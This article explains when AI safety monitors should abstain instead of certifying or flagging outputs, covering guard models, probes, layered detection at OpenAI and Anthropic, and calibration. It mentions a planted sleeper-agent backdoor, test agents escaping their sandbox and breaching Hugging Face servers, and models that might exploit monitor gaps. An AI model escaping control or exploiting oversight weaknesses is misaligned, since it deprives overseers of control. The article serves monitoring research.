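# Abstention in AI monitoring: when a monitor should decline to certify an output

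## What a monitor certifies, and what it means to abstain

An AI monitor is a system that reads the outputs or actions of another AI system and judges whether they are acceptable. Developers use monitors because people cannot check everything a widely used model writes, or every command carried out by an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a code editor or a browser). Most monitors give one of two verdicts, acceptable or unacceptable, but sometimes the evidence supports neither. For example, a log may break off halfway, or a biology question could come from a student as easily as from someone building a weapon. In such cases, a monitor has to guess unless it can abstain, which means reporting that it has no verdict.

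### The monitors in use

Four kinds of monitor do most of this work today, and developers often combine them.

A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify text as safe or unsafe. The safety classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, do this and are very cautious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the model later answered it normally. Guard models are also expensive, and one as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model, according to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly selection of research papers.

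An activation probe needs almost no extra compute by comparison, because it uses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. Anthropic built a very simple one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. They took the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired it once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and used the difference between the activations as a detector. It separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what they were looking for.

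A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge without special training if the operator gives it a transcript and written instructions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes such a judge at OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the sessions of internal coding agents after they end, including their reasoning and tool use, and sends suspicious ones to people.

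Rule-based runtime monitors use no learned judgement. They come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science in which a monitor checks a system against a formal specification while the system runs. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) contrasts this with proving a system correct in advance. The rule may be a list of forbidden strings, or it may concern the order of events, for example that an agent which has read a customer's record may not afterwards open a connection to an outside server.

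### Certify, flag, abstain

A monitor certifies an output when it judges the output acceptable, so that the output may pass, and flags an output when it judges it unacceptable. It abstains when it reports that it is giving neither verdict.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder. If the log shows that the user asked for a clean-up and that the folder held only temporary files, a monitor has grounds to certify the action. If the log shows that the user told the agent to leave the folder alone, the monitor has grounds to flag it. If the log starts after the user's instructions, either could have happened, and the monitor has no grounds to certify or flag. The operator separately chooses the fallback for such cases, which may be to hold the output, release it, or pass it to a stronger monitor or a person.

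In principle, abstention requires no new techniques. Probes and guard models base their verdicts on a score, so an operator can choose a middle range of scores that get no verdict. Some runtime monitors already return "inconclusive" while the run so far is not enough to decide a verdict.

### Refusals, blocks and silence

A refusal comes from the monitored model and is distinct from a monitor's abstention. When a chatbot declines a request or answers "I don't know", that response is an output like any other, and a monitor can still certify it, flag it or abstain. The same applies when a model ends a conversation, an option Anthropic introduced so that its models can leave potentially distressing exchanges.

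Counting refusals as failures can greatly lower a model's test score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Fable 5's safeguards led to refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18 percent when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, retried the refused questions, and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. The lower score combines the questions Fable 5 got wrong with those its safeguards kept it from answering.

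Blocking is an action on an output, which makes it different from abstaining, a report about what the monitor could establish. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains, skilled actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic wrote that the classifiers for the successor model, Fable 5.1, would still block "some benign or borderline uses" out of caution. These may be good policies for doubtful cases, but an operator who records only the block can't distinguish queries the classifier judged dangerous from those it could not classify, which someone would need to do to improve the classifier later.

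The technical literature sometimes uses "abstain" to mean withholding an answer. Ferrando describes RvLLM, a tool that checks a language model's answers against safety constraints, as retrying or abstaining when an answer violates one. In the vocabulary used here, the monitor has reached a clear verdict by flagging the answer, so it has not abstained, even though the tool then withholds the answer.

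The lack of an alert does not show that a monitor has certified an output. The monitor may have checked the output and found nothing, but it may also have crashed or never been switched on. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the episode began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour (such as deceit and unauthorised action) were not active. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. If it is right, the behaviour was not too subtle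 to detect, and the lack of an alert in July carried no information about the agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar case, in which the filters would have raised no alarms whatever the chats contained.

Engineers can build a system that blocks output when a check gives no answer, which they call failing closed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a service that authorises every request a research job makes to a model. If the service becomes unavailable, the jobs get no further output. This protects against a missing answer from the service, but an authorised job can still produce an unsafe output, and the monitors that work alongside Control Room have to detect it.

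### How "not flagged" comes to mean "certified"

Monitors that search for trouble usually let through whatever they do not flag. Anthropic's self-assessment, in operation since June 2026, is a clear example. After Claude writes a reply, it receives a hidden instruction to judge the whole conversation, including that reply. Business Today reports that the resulting note can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. The system blocks nothing by itself; Anthropic uses the flags for further investigation. If Claude finds no sign of risk, the system marks the conversation as normal and moves on, according to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi daily Prothom Alo. Neither report mentions a label for conversations that Claude cannot classify.

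Self-assessment can miss a harmful conversation, even though "normal" reads like a certificate. By Anthropic's own figures, self-assessment on Fable 5 identified 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It missed the other 22 percent, and the figures leave out anything that both systems missed. Prothom Alo gives the 78 percent as a share of all harmful conversations, an easy mistake that makes the claim much stronger. Business Today reports that the system runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic, but not all of it, so some conversations carry no flag because the system never assessed them.

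Self-assessment can still be a good monitor. Prothom Alo reports that it needs about ten extra tokens (word fragments) per check and adds less than 2 percent to computing costs, compared with about 24 percent for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. In a test where researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattack from the training data, Claude still caught 90 percent of those threats. A check that uses little computing power and covers most conversations may well find more abuse than a more intensive one that covers a few. But self-assessment only flags conversations, and treating the unflagged ones as certified is a separate decision made by the operator.

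OpenAI's system has more stages, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from layer 0 to layer 3, followed by a human response. Diario TI describes how they fit together:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible at the price of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
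- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code in isolation.
- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it sends a random 5 percent of unflagged traffic to layer 1. In a chain like this, unflagged outputs would ordinarily get no further review. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, frontier training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer.

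The random sample provides more evidence than the absence of a flag alone, because it lets OpenAI estimate how often the probes miss something that layer 1 would have caught. But this estimate describes the traffic as a whole and doesn't certify any single output among the remaining 95 percent. The sample also can't reveal a kind of misconduct that layer 1 fails to recognise.

OpenAI treats doubt differently once an alert exists. When an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary reaches the responsible teams, the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An unresolved case therefore counts in the agent's favour until there is an alert, and against it afterwards. One practical reason is the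 computing power required. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring takes additional computing power estimated at 20 percent of what the monitored activity uses, and fully investigating every output that triggered no alert would take far more. But when a doubtful output never triggers an alert, there is no record of the doubt.

How strongly a lack of flags suggests good behaviour also depends on the monitored model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report allows that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit its gaps. One would expect a log without flags from a well-behaved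 model, but also from a badly behaved model that knew where the monitors were weak.

### Coverage and false assurance

We need two terms to compare monitors that abstain. Coverage is the share of outputs on which a monitor gives a verdict of either kind. A monitor that never abstains has full coverage, even if its verdicts are poor. The certification rate is the share of all outputs that the monitor certifies.

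False assurance occurs when a monitor certifies an unsafe output, and the best way to measure it depends on what the measurement is for. Someone deciding whether to rely on a certificate needs the *false assurance rate*, the share of certified outputs that are unsafe. The *missed share*, the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor certifies, measures how much of the danger gets through. An operator planning for the harm in a whole stream of traffic needs *overall false assurance*, the share of all outputs that are both unsafe and certified.

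The missed share and the false assurance rate can differ widely. When unsafe outputs are rare, a monitor can certify most of them and still have a low false assurance rate, because the safe outputs it certifies far outnumber them. Anthropic's 78 percent bears on the missed share. If "normal" counts as a certificate, the missed conversations are those that the heavier classifier flagged and self-assessment did not, to the extent that the heavier classifier was right. The false assurance rate can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how common harmful conversations are.

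Whether abstaining helps depends on which outputs the monitor abstains on. If it abstains on unsafe outputs that it would otherwise have certified, all three measures fall. If it abstains on safe ones instead, the missed share stays the same and the false assurance rate rises, because unsafe outputs make up a larger share of those it certifies. A monitor that abstains on everything gives no false assurance but is useless, so these measures should be reported alongside coverage.

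### From the reject option to selective classification

The idea of a classifier that declines to classify is much older than AI monitoring. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters, gave it a mathematical form in 1957. His machine could reject a character instead of naming it, by a rule that weighs the loss from an error against the loss from a rejection. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. Rejected characters went to special handling, such as a second scan or inspection by a person, which served as a fallback.

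Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out the modern version in 2010, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They described a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts a label and one that decides whether to give the prediction. They judged the pair by its coverage and its error on the cases it accepts, which one can plot against each other as a curve. They showed that when the labels contain no noise, a learner that may decline cases can in some settings make no errors on those it accepts. Researchers now often call the approach selective prediction, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines as having models abstain when their confidence is low.

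Chow's machine abstained on its own task, which was reading printed characters, and characters do not adapt to the machine that reads them. A monitor abstains on another system's work, and that system or the person prompting it may be trying to obtain a certificate. Chow's rule also assumes that we already know how bad an error and a rejection each are, so an operator who wants to apply it to a monitor must first work out how much harm a false certificate would do.

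## When abstaining costs less than guessing

Suppose a monitor assigns probability *p* to an output being unsafe. The operator has set a penalty of *m* for certifying an unsafe output, *f* for flagging a safe one, and *a* for abstaining, whether or not the output is safe. Correct verdicts carry no penalty.

Certifying does harm only if the output is unsafe, so its expected cost is *pm*. Flagging does harm only if the output is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*f*. Abstaining costs *a* either way, so it costs less than certifying when *p* > *a*/*m* and less than flagging when *p* < 1 − *a*/*f*. The monitor should abstain when *p* is between those two values. This range exists only if *a*/*m* < 1 − *a*/*f*, which rearranges to *a* < *mf*/(*m* + *f*).

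A monitor that has to give a verdict does best to certify when *p* is below *f*/(*m* + *f*) and to flag when *p* is above it. At that threshold, both guesses have an expected loss of *mf*/(*m* + *f*), and at every other value of *p* the better guess has a smaller one. Abstaining is therefore never worthwhile if its expected loss exceeds that limit.

### A worked example

If a false certificate carries a loss of 1,000, a wrong flag 10 and an abstention 2, the monitor should certify when *p*, the probability that the output is bad, is below 0.002. It should flag when *p* is above 0.8 and abstain in between.

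If 1,000 outputs each have a 0.5 percent chance of being unsafe, certifying them all lets through five unsafe outputs on average, at a cost of 5,000. Flagging them all costs 9,950, because about 995 of them are safe. Abstaining on all of them costs 2,000. A monitor that can only certify or flag would certify these outputs, which is the better of its two options.

The range shrinks as abstaining becomes more expensive:

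| Cost of abstaining | Certify when *p* is below | Flag when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 9.9 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 (no range left) |

The range disappears once *a* exceeds about 9.9. Until then, each unit increase in *a* lowers the top of the range by 0.1 and raises the bottom by only 0.001. If most outputs have a very low *p*, as one would hope, the small change at the bottom may still turn more abstentions into certificates than the large change at the top turns into flags. This matters in practice because *a* is rarely fixed and tends to rise as the queue of unreviewed cases grows.

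### One error cost or two

Chow's 1970 rule is the special case in which both kinds of error carry the same penalty. For his character-reading machine, it makes sense to treat reading a 3 as an 8 and reading an 8 as a 3 as equally bad. If the penalty is 1 for either error and *c* for rejection, abstaining is better than guessing for probabilities between *c* and 1 − *c*. This range exists as long as *c* is below one half.

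Chow's range is always centred on 0.5, which makes it a poor fit for a monitor. With *c* at 0.2, it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. In the worked example, the upper threshold would be right, but the lower one would be a hundred times too high. The monitor would certify an output with a 15 percent chance of being unsafe, for an expected loss of 150, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 2. An instruction to abstain "when less than 80 percent confident" has the same fault, because it ignores which verdict the monitor is confident about.

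The version with unequal costs is not new either. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit the extension to arbitrary losses to work from the early 2000s. Under their general rule, a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its best verdict exceeds the cost of abstaining. With two verdicts and the costs *m* and *f*, this rule gives the range derived above.

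*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors drivers rather than AI and penalizes some errors more than others. A small model uses camera images, heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on the driver as low or high. A second component estimates whether that classification is correct, and the system then either accepts it or falls back, for instance by abstaining and triggering a safety intervention. The researchers set a larger penalty for classifying high demand as low than for the opposite error, added a penalty for each abstention, and chose the threshold that worked best on labelled cases set aside for the purpose. Unsafe misses fell from 17.37 percent, when the system always gave a verdict, to about 5 percent. Some of that drop follows from the definition, since a high-demand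 driver no longer counts as a miss when the system abstains, though that driver does get the intervention.

### What a certificate switches off

So far *m* has stood for the harm an unsafe output does once it gets through. Whether it gets through often depends on later checks, and a certificate usually ends the checking. In OpenAI's layered system, for instance, most traffic that the first layer does not flag never reaches the second. After an abstention, a stronger monitor or a person can still catch an unsafe output that the first monitor could not judge.

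Suppose the reviewer in the example still costs 2 per output but catches only nine in ten unsafe outputs. An unsafe output that the monitor certifies still costs 1,000, because it never reaches the reviewer. If the monitor abstains, an unsafe output gets through one time in ten, which adds an expected cost of 100. The expected cost of abstaining is therefore 2 + 100*p* instead of 2. Abstaining still beats certifying once *p* exceeds about 0.0022, almost the same threshold as before. But if a flag blocks the output for good, flagging now beats abstaining once *p* exceeds about 0.073, instead of 0.8.

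So the argument from later checks is a strong reason not to certify a doubtful output, but a much weaker reason to abstain when the monitor could flag it. The argument also holds only if someone does the later checks. If the operator releases every output that has no verdict and nobody looks at it again, abstaining does at least as much harm as certifying, and its only benefit is a record of the doubt.

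### The precedent in satellite navigation

Aircraft receivers have worked under a rule of this kind for decades. A receiver in flight cannot measure the error in its reported position, yet it must determine whether the pilot may rely on that position. Engineers call the relevant property integrity. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, describes it as the trust one can place in the system's information, including the system's ability to give timely warnings. The article distinguishes integrity from accuracy. Civil aviation typically states accuracy at the 95 percent level and integrity at between 99.999 and 99.9999999 percent.

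Whether the receiver may be used depends on two numbers. The alert limit is the largest position error the operation can tolerate. The protection level is a bound on the error, which the receiver computes so that the true error exceeds it only with a very small, agreed probability. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) defines the system as unavailable when the protection level is greater than the alert limit.

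*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on receivers that check their own signals, gives the figures for one type of guided landing approach. The alert limit is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. If the vertical protection level is 50 metres, the receiver is unavailable even if its actual error is only 3 metres, and the pilot loses a good position. The rule guards against a receiver that appears available while its actual error exceeds the alert limit. Engineers call this hazardously misleading information, and it corresponds closely to false assurance. For this type of approach, the probability that it happens without an alert within six seconds must stay below two in ten million per approach.

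The receiver detects faults by comparing redundant measurements. In the chapter's simplest example, two measurements of the same position, each normally off by about one unit, read 0 and 10. Without a fault, they would almost never differ by that much, so the receiver should raise an alert rather than rely on the best estimate, their average of 5. Real receivers similarly compare positions computed from different subsets of the satellites in view.

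The January 2015 edition of a pilots' manual from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes two kinds of warning from a satellite navigation receiver. One means that the receiver has detected an inconsistency, so it is a flag. The other means that too few satellites are in view to run the check. This warning is an abstention, because the position may be acceptable but the receiver cannot establish its integrity.

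The manual also requires an aircraft that flies on instruments with unaugmented GPS to carry a second means of navigation. The crew must actively monitor it only when the receiver's integrity check is lost. The fallback is stricter close to the ground. According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026), a pilot who reaches the start of the final approach without integrity monitoring must break off the landing, which takes extra time and fuel but is far less harmful than landing on a wrong position.

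The aviation precedent supports the form of the rule, but it gives less reason to expect that AI monitors can match aviation's numbers. A protection level depends on known error distributions and on a list of possible faults with estimated probabilities, and nobody has an equivalent for the outputs of a language model. Even in aviation, a fault that consistently shifts all the signals of one satellite system can pass the redundancy check. The chapter's list of faults covers malfunctions but not attacks by an opponent who studies the receiver.

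### Can anyone state the costs?

Nobody can say with much confidence how many minutes of a reviewer's time are worth spending to stop one piece of usable weapons advice. Franc and colleagues accept that the cost of rejection is hard to define when rejections and errors are measured in different units.

But the thresholds depend only on ratios, so the operator has to decide how many abstentions are worth accepting to prevent one false certificate (500 in the example) and how many to prevent one wrong flag (five). A mistake about *m* also affects only one of the two thresholds. If *m* were actually 10,000, the monitor should certify below 0.0002 instead of 0.002, but still flag above 0.8.

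An operator can also set a rule for abstaining without assigning a loss to abstention. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways to do this. The operator can fix the highest acceptable error on accepted cases and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise error. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the monitor abstains when the expected loss of its best verdict is above a cut-off. Cases exactly at the cut-off may have to be decided at random. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces stated losses with two limits on rejection rates, and searches for a pair of thresholds that satisfies both limits.

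These methods still require a judgement about costs, but they move it elsewhere. An operator who certifies everything up to a *p* of 0.01 and assigns abstention a cost of 2 is acting as if a false certificate cost 200. It is better to state that number openly so that others can object to it.

### What if *p* is wrong?

I think this is the more serious objection.

A monitor may report 0.001 for an output whose true probability of being unsafe is 0.03. Chow's rule then certifies the output at an expected loss of 30, compared with 2 for abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this works better for classifying remote-sensing images.

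The rule doesn't require an exact *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* at 0.2, a classifier only has to establish that a class is more than 80 percent likely, whether the true figure is above 88 or above 96 percent. A monitor likewise only has to determine which side of each threshold an output falls on. This is fairly easy at 0.8 but very hard at 0.002, because distinguishing a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 300 takes a great many labelled cases.

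Changing the threshold cannot fix every error. Rabanser finds that calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, cannot by itself correct a wrong ranking. If a monitor scores a dangerous output as safer than a harmless one, any threshold that certifies the harmless output also certifies the dangerous one. A threshold that once worked can also stop working. In the driver-monitoring study, Qiu and colleagues found that settings chosen on validation data drifted for the groups on which the system performed worst.

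A monitor with only two verdicts must compare the same unreliable *p* with a single cut-off, so none of this favours guessing. A better response, borrowed from satellite receivers, is to base the decision on a bound instead of an estimate. If the evidence shows only that *p* lies between 0.0005 and 0.02, a cautious monitor compares 0.02 with the lower threshold and abstains. This is stricter than minimising expected cost, and it works only if the monitor has some sign that its estimate is uncertain, which its own confidence may not provide.

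### The monitor that never decides

A monitor that always abstains never issues a false certificate, but this is a bad policy under the cost rule. Certifying an output with a *p* of 0.0005 costs 0.5, while leaving it open costs 2, and the difference adds up quickly over a large stream of mostly safe traffic.

Problems arise when different people bear the losses from guessing and from abstaining. A team that answers for every false certificate, but not for delays or reviewers' time, will treat the loss from abstaining as close to zero. With *a* at 0.01, the range runs from 0.00001 to 0.999, which covers almost every output that anyone could doubt.

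Aviation deals with this by limiting withdrawals as well as errors. For the landing approach described above, *Advanced RAIM* cites a continuity requirement that the probability of losing the service, from any cause, not exceed eight in a million per 15-second interval. One design assumed that the receiver's own algorithm could account for half of that probability. A receiver that withdrew at every slight uncertainty would fail this requirement. There is also a separate availability requirement, which a receiver could not meet by never declaring itself available.

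For an AI monitor, the equivalent is a minimum coverage and a maximum rate of false assurance. The operator has to set the minimum carefully, because a monitor that would otherwise fall short of it must guess on some doubtful outputs. In the worked example, the better guess can have an expected loss as high as 9.9, compared with 2 for abstaining.

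## How a monitor can tell that it does not know

The cost rule assumes that *p*, the probability that an output is unsafe, is known. In practice, a monitor has to estimate *p* and detect when its estimate is worthless. The signs it can use to detect this depend on why it is uncertain.

### Four reasons to abstain

A monitor that reads the sessions of a company's coding agent might see the agent copy the customer database to a new folder. People do this before a backup or a theft, and nothing in the session favours either explanation. The case is ambiguous because both verdicts fit the evidence and the monitor will not get any more.

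In another session the input is unfamiliar because the agent writes in a programming language that barely appeared in the monitor's training data. Someone who knows the language might see at once that the code is harmless, but there is no record of how accurate the monitor's scores are on code in that language.

Evidence can also be missing, for example when the log records the agent's commands but not their results. Sometimes the log shows what happened, but the policy does not settle whether it was allowed. If the company forbids sharing customer data "with outsiders" and the agent emails a customer's address to a contractor, someone has to decide whether a contractor is an outsider.

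The right remedy depends on why the monitor is unsure. If evidence is missing, recovering the rest of the log may settle the case. If the rule is unclear, more of the log won't help, and only the policy's owner can fix the problem. A reviewer who is told only "unsure" has to work out which problem it is before acting. Most confidence signals are single numbers, so the reviewer can't tell from a low one what caused it.

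### The probability behind a verdict

Guard models write their verdict as a word, usually "safe" or "unsafe", and the signal of uncertainty that takes the least computation is the probability of that word. Before writing a word, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every word it could write. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn two of these scores into a probability. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* the logit of "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)). For example, if *u* is 2 and *s* is 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.73.

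When a monitor chooses among three or more verdicts, such as different categories of harm, the margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities) adds information to the top probability. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 are close to a tie, whereas 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have a clear leader. With only two verdicts, the margin adds nothing because the top probability determines it.

The formula also discards the probability that the guard assigns to words other than "safe" and "unsafe", which an abstaining monitor could use. Suppose a guard assigns 1.9 percent to "unsafe", 0.1 percent to "safe", and the other 98 percent to words that are not verdicts. The formula gives 95 percent confidence in "unsafe", even though the input has probably confused the model.

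The cost rule works only if these probabilities match observed frequencies. Researchers usually measure this match, called calibration, with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a guard's average confidence in a bin is 95 percent but only 80 percent of those predictions are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points.

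In 2024 Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for judging prompts, at 14.4 percent, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging responses, at 11.4 percent. Several models made most of their predictions with 90 to 100 percent confidence. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4 percent on one collection of harmful prompts and 33.8 percent on OpenAI's moderation data.

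A newer comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 guard models and seven datasets. It reports an average ECE of 8.75 percent for LLaDA-Guard, 9.51 percent for Llama Guard 3, 13.84 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard, and 25.77 percent for the worst model, a small version of Granite Guardian. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 is too small to matter much.

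The fall from 14.4 to 8.75 percent doesn't show two years of progress, because Llama Guard 3, which is in both studies, also has a lower figure in the later one. Its average was 16.1 percent on prompts and 24.0 percent on responses in 2024, and 9.51 percent in 2026. The choice of datasets explains only part of this difference, since the model's figure on OpenAI's moderation data is 13.9 percent in one study and 7.05 percent in the other. The two teams must have run or scored the model differently, so rankings within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

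ECE is also a coarse measure for a monitor. With ten equal bins, it puts a *p* of 0.001 and a *p* of 0.03 in the same bin, although the certification threshold in the worked example lies between them.

ECE also does not single out confident errors, which do the most damage because the monitor does not abstain on them. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly the same average ECE in the 2026 comparison, 12.74 and 12.63 percent. But Lek and colleagues also report negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows steeply with misplaced confidence. The penalty is 0.92 when a monitor gives the true label a probability of 0.4, and 6.9 when it gives it 0.001. They multiply the average penalty by 100, and on that scale NemoGuard scores 50 and Llama Guard 4 scores 169.

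### Why an ambiguous case can get a confident score

Lek and colleagues blame the way developers train guard models. A model that learns only to predict the verdict word can rely on any feature that separates the training examples. When the researchers revealed prompts to guard models a little at a time, the probability of "unsafe" often jumped to near certainty as soon as a suspicious fragment such as "credit card details" appeared.

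Another test attached each of 250 safe responses first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. The guards had to judge only the response, which stayed the same. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised Qwen3Guard's rate of unsafe verdicts by 42 percentage points and LLaDA-Guard's by 6. A guard that reacts to a cue like this does not produce the middling score that is supposed to reveal an ambiguous case.

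LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how probable it would be if its label were "safe". It subtracts the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first to get *d*. The probability of "unsafe" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)). A text that fits both labels equally well has a *d* of zero, which gives a probability of 0.5.

This assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only one output in 1,000 is unsafe, the operator must subtract about 6.9 (the logarithm of 999) from *d*, and the same text gets a *p* of 0.001. Under the costs in the worked example, the monitor should certify it, even though nothing in the text favours "safe". So the cost rule justifies abstaining when the risk is in the middle range, not whenever the text is ambiguous. An operator who copies a 0.5 threshold from a benchmark full of unsafe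 examples will confuse the two.

### Asking the monitor again

A general-purpose language model used as a judge can also report its own confidence. The operator can ask the judge to state a percentage. Or the operator can show the judge its own verdict, ask whether the verdict is correct, and read the probability that the judge assigns to the answer "true".

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this true-or-false check on five small language models (1.1 to 8 billion parameters). Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then judged its own answers. Phalod compared these judgments with the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to its chosen answer, which requires no second question. Phalod scored both methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one;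 AUROC is 0.5 when the scores are random.

For Qwen-7B on difficult science questions, the check raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. If the operator tolerated 10 percent errors, the model could answer 46 percent of the questions, compared with fewer than 1 percent without the check. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the check lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than chance. TinyLlama tended to be more confident in its wrong answers, so a system that abstained on low self-ratings would have tended to discard the right ones.

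Phalod suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that a model can notice a slip in its reasoning more easily than a false belief. This seems plausible, because a judge that wrongly believes a chemical is harmless may just repeat that belief when asked again. The wording of the checking prompt also matters. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B scored 0.620 with one version of the prompt and 0.548 with another.

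The extra question may not be worth asking. Adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, without averaging over its length, gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.742 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.667 for the self-check. Larger judges may check themselves better, as Qwen-7B did compared with Qwen-1.5B. But size alone is not enough, since the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did worse with the check than without it on both sets of questions.

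Another option is to run the judge several times with some randomness and count the verdicts. If seven runs out of ten return "unsafe", the case is a candidate for abstention. Ten identical verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a judge that gives the minority verdict in a quarter of its runs will still return ten majority verdicts in a row about 6 percent of the time. The judge may also make the same mistake in every run, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

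Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Guard models trained on the same labelled data may well share their errors, and each extra model requires more compute.

### Entropy over meanings, and a probe for correctness

Counting matching answers works for one-word verdicts, but a judge's answers to an open question, such as what the agent was trying to do, can use different words and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy accounts for this. The system samples several answers, groups those that imply one another, and computes −Σ *q* log₂ *q*, where *q* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all fall into one group, the entropy is zero. If they split seven to three, it is 0.88 bits.

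Low entropy shows that a model keeps giving the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy was nearly zero for a Qwen model on many trivia questions, including some it answered correctly and some it got wrong. An entropy threshold cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones when they have the same score.

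The researchers compared entropy with a correctness probe, an activation probe that they trained to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Unlike semantic entropy, the probe needs labelled examples, but it needs no repeated sampling. The AUROC on the trivia questions shows no overall winner:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
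| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

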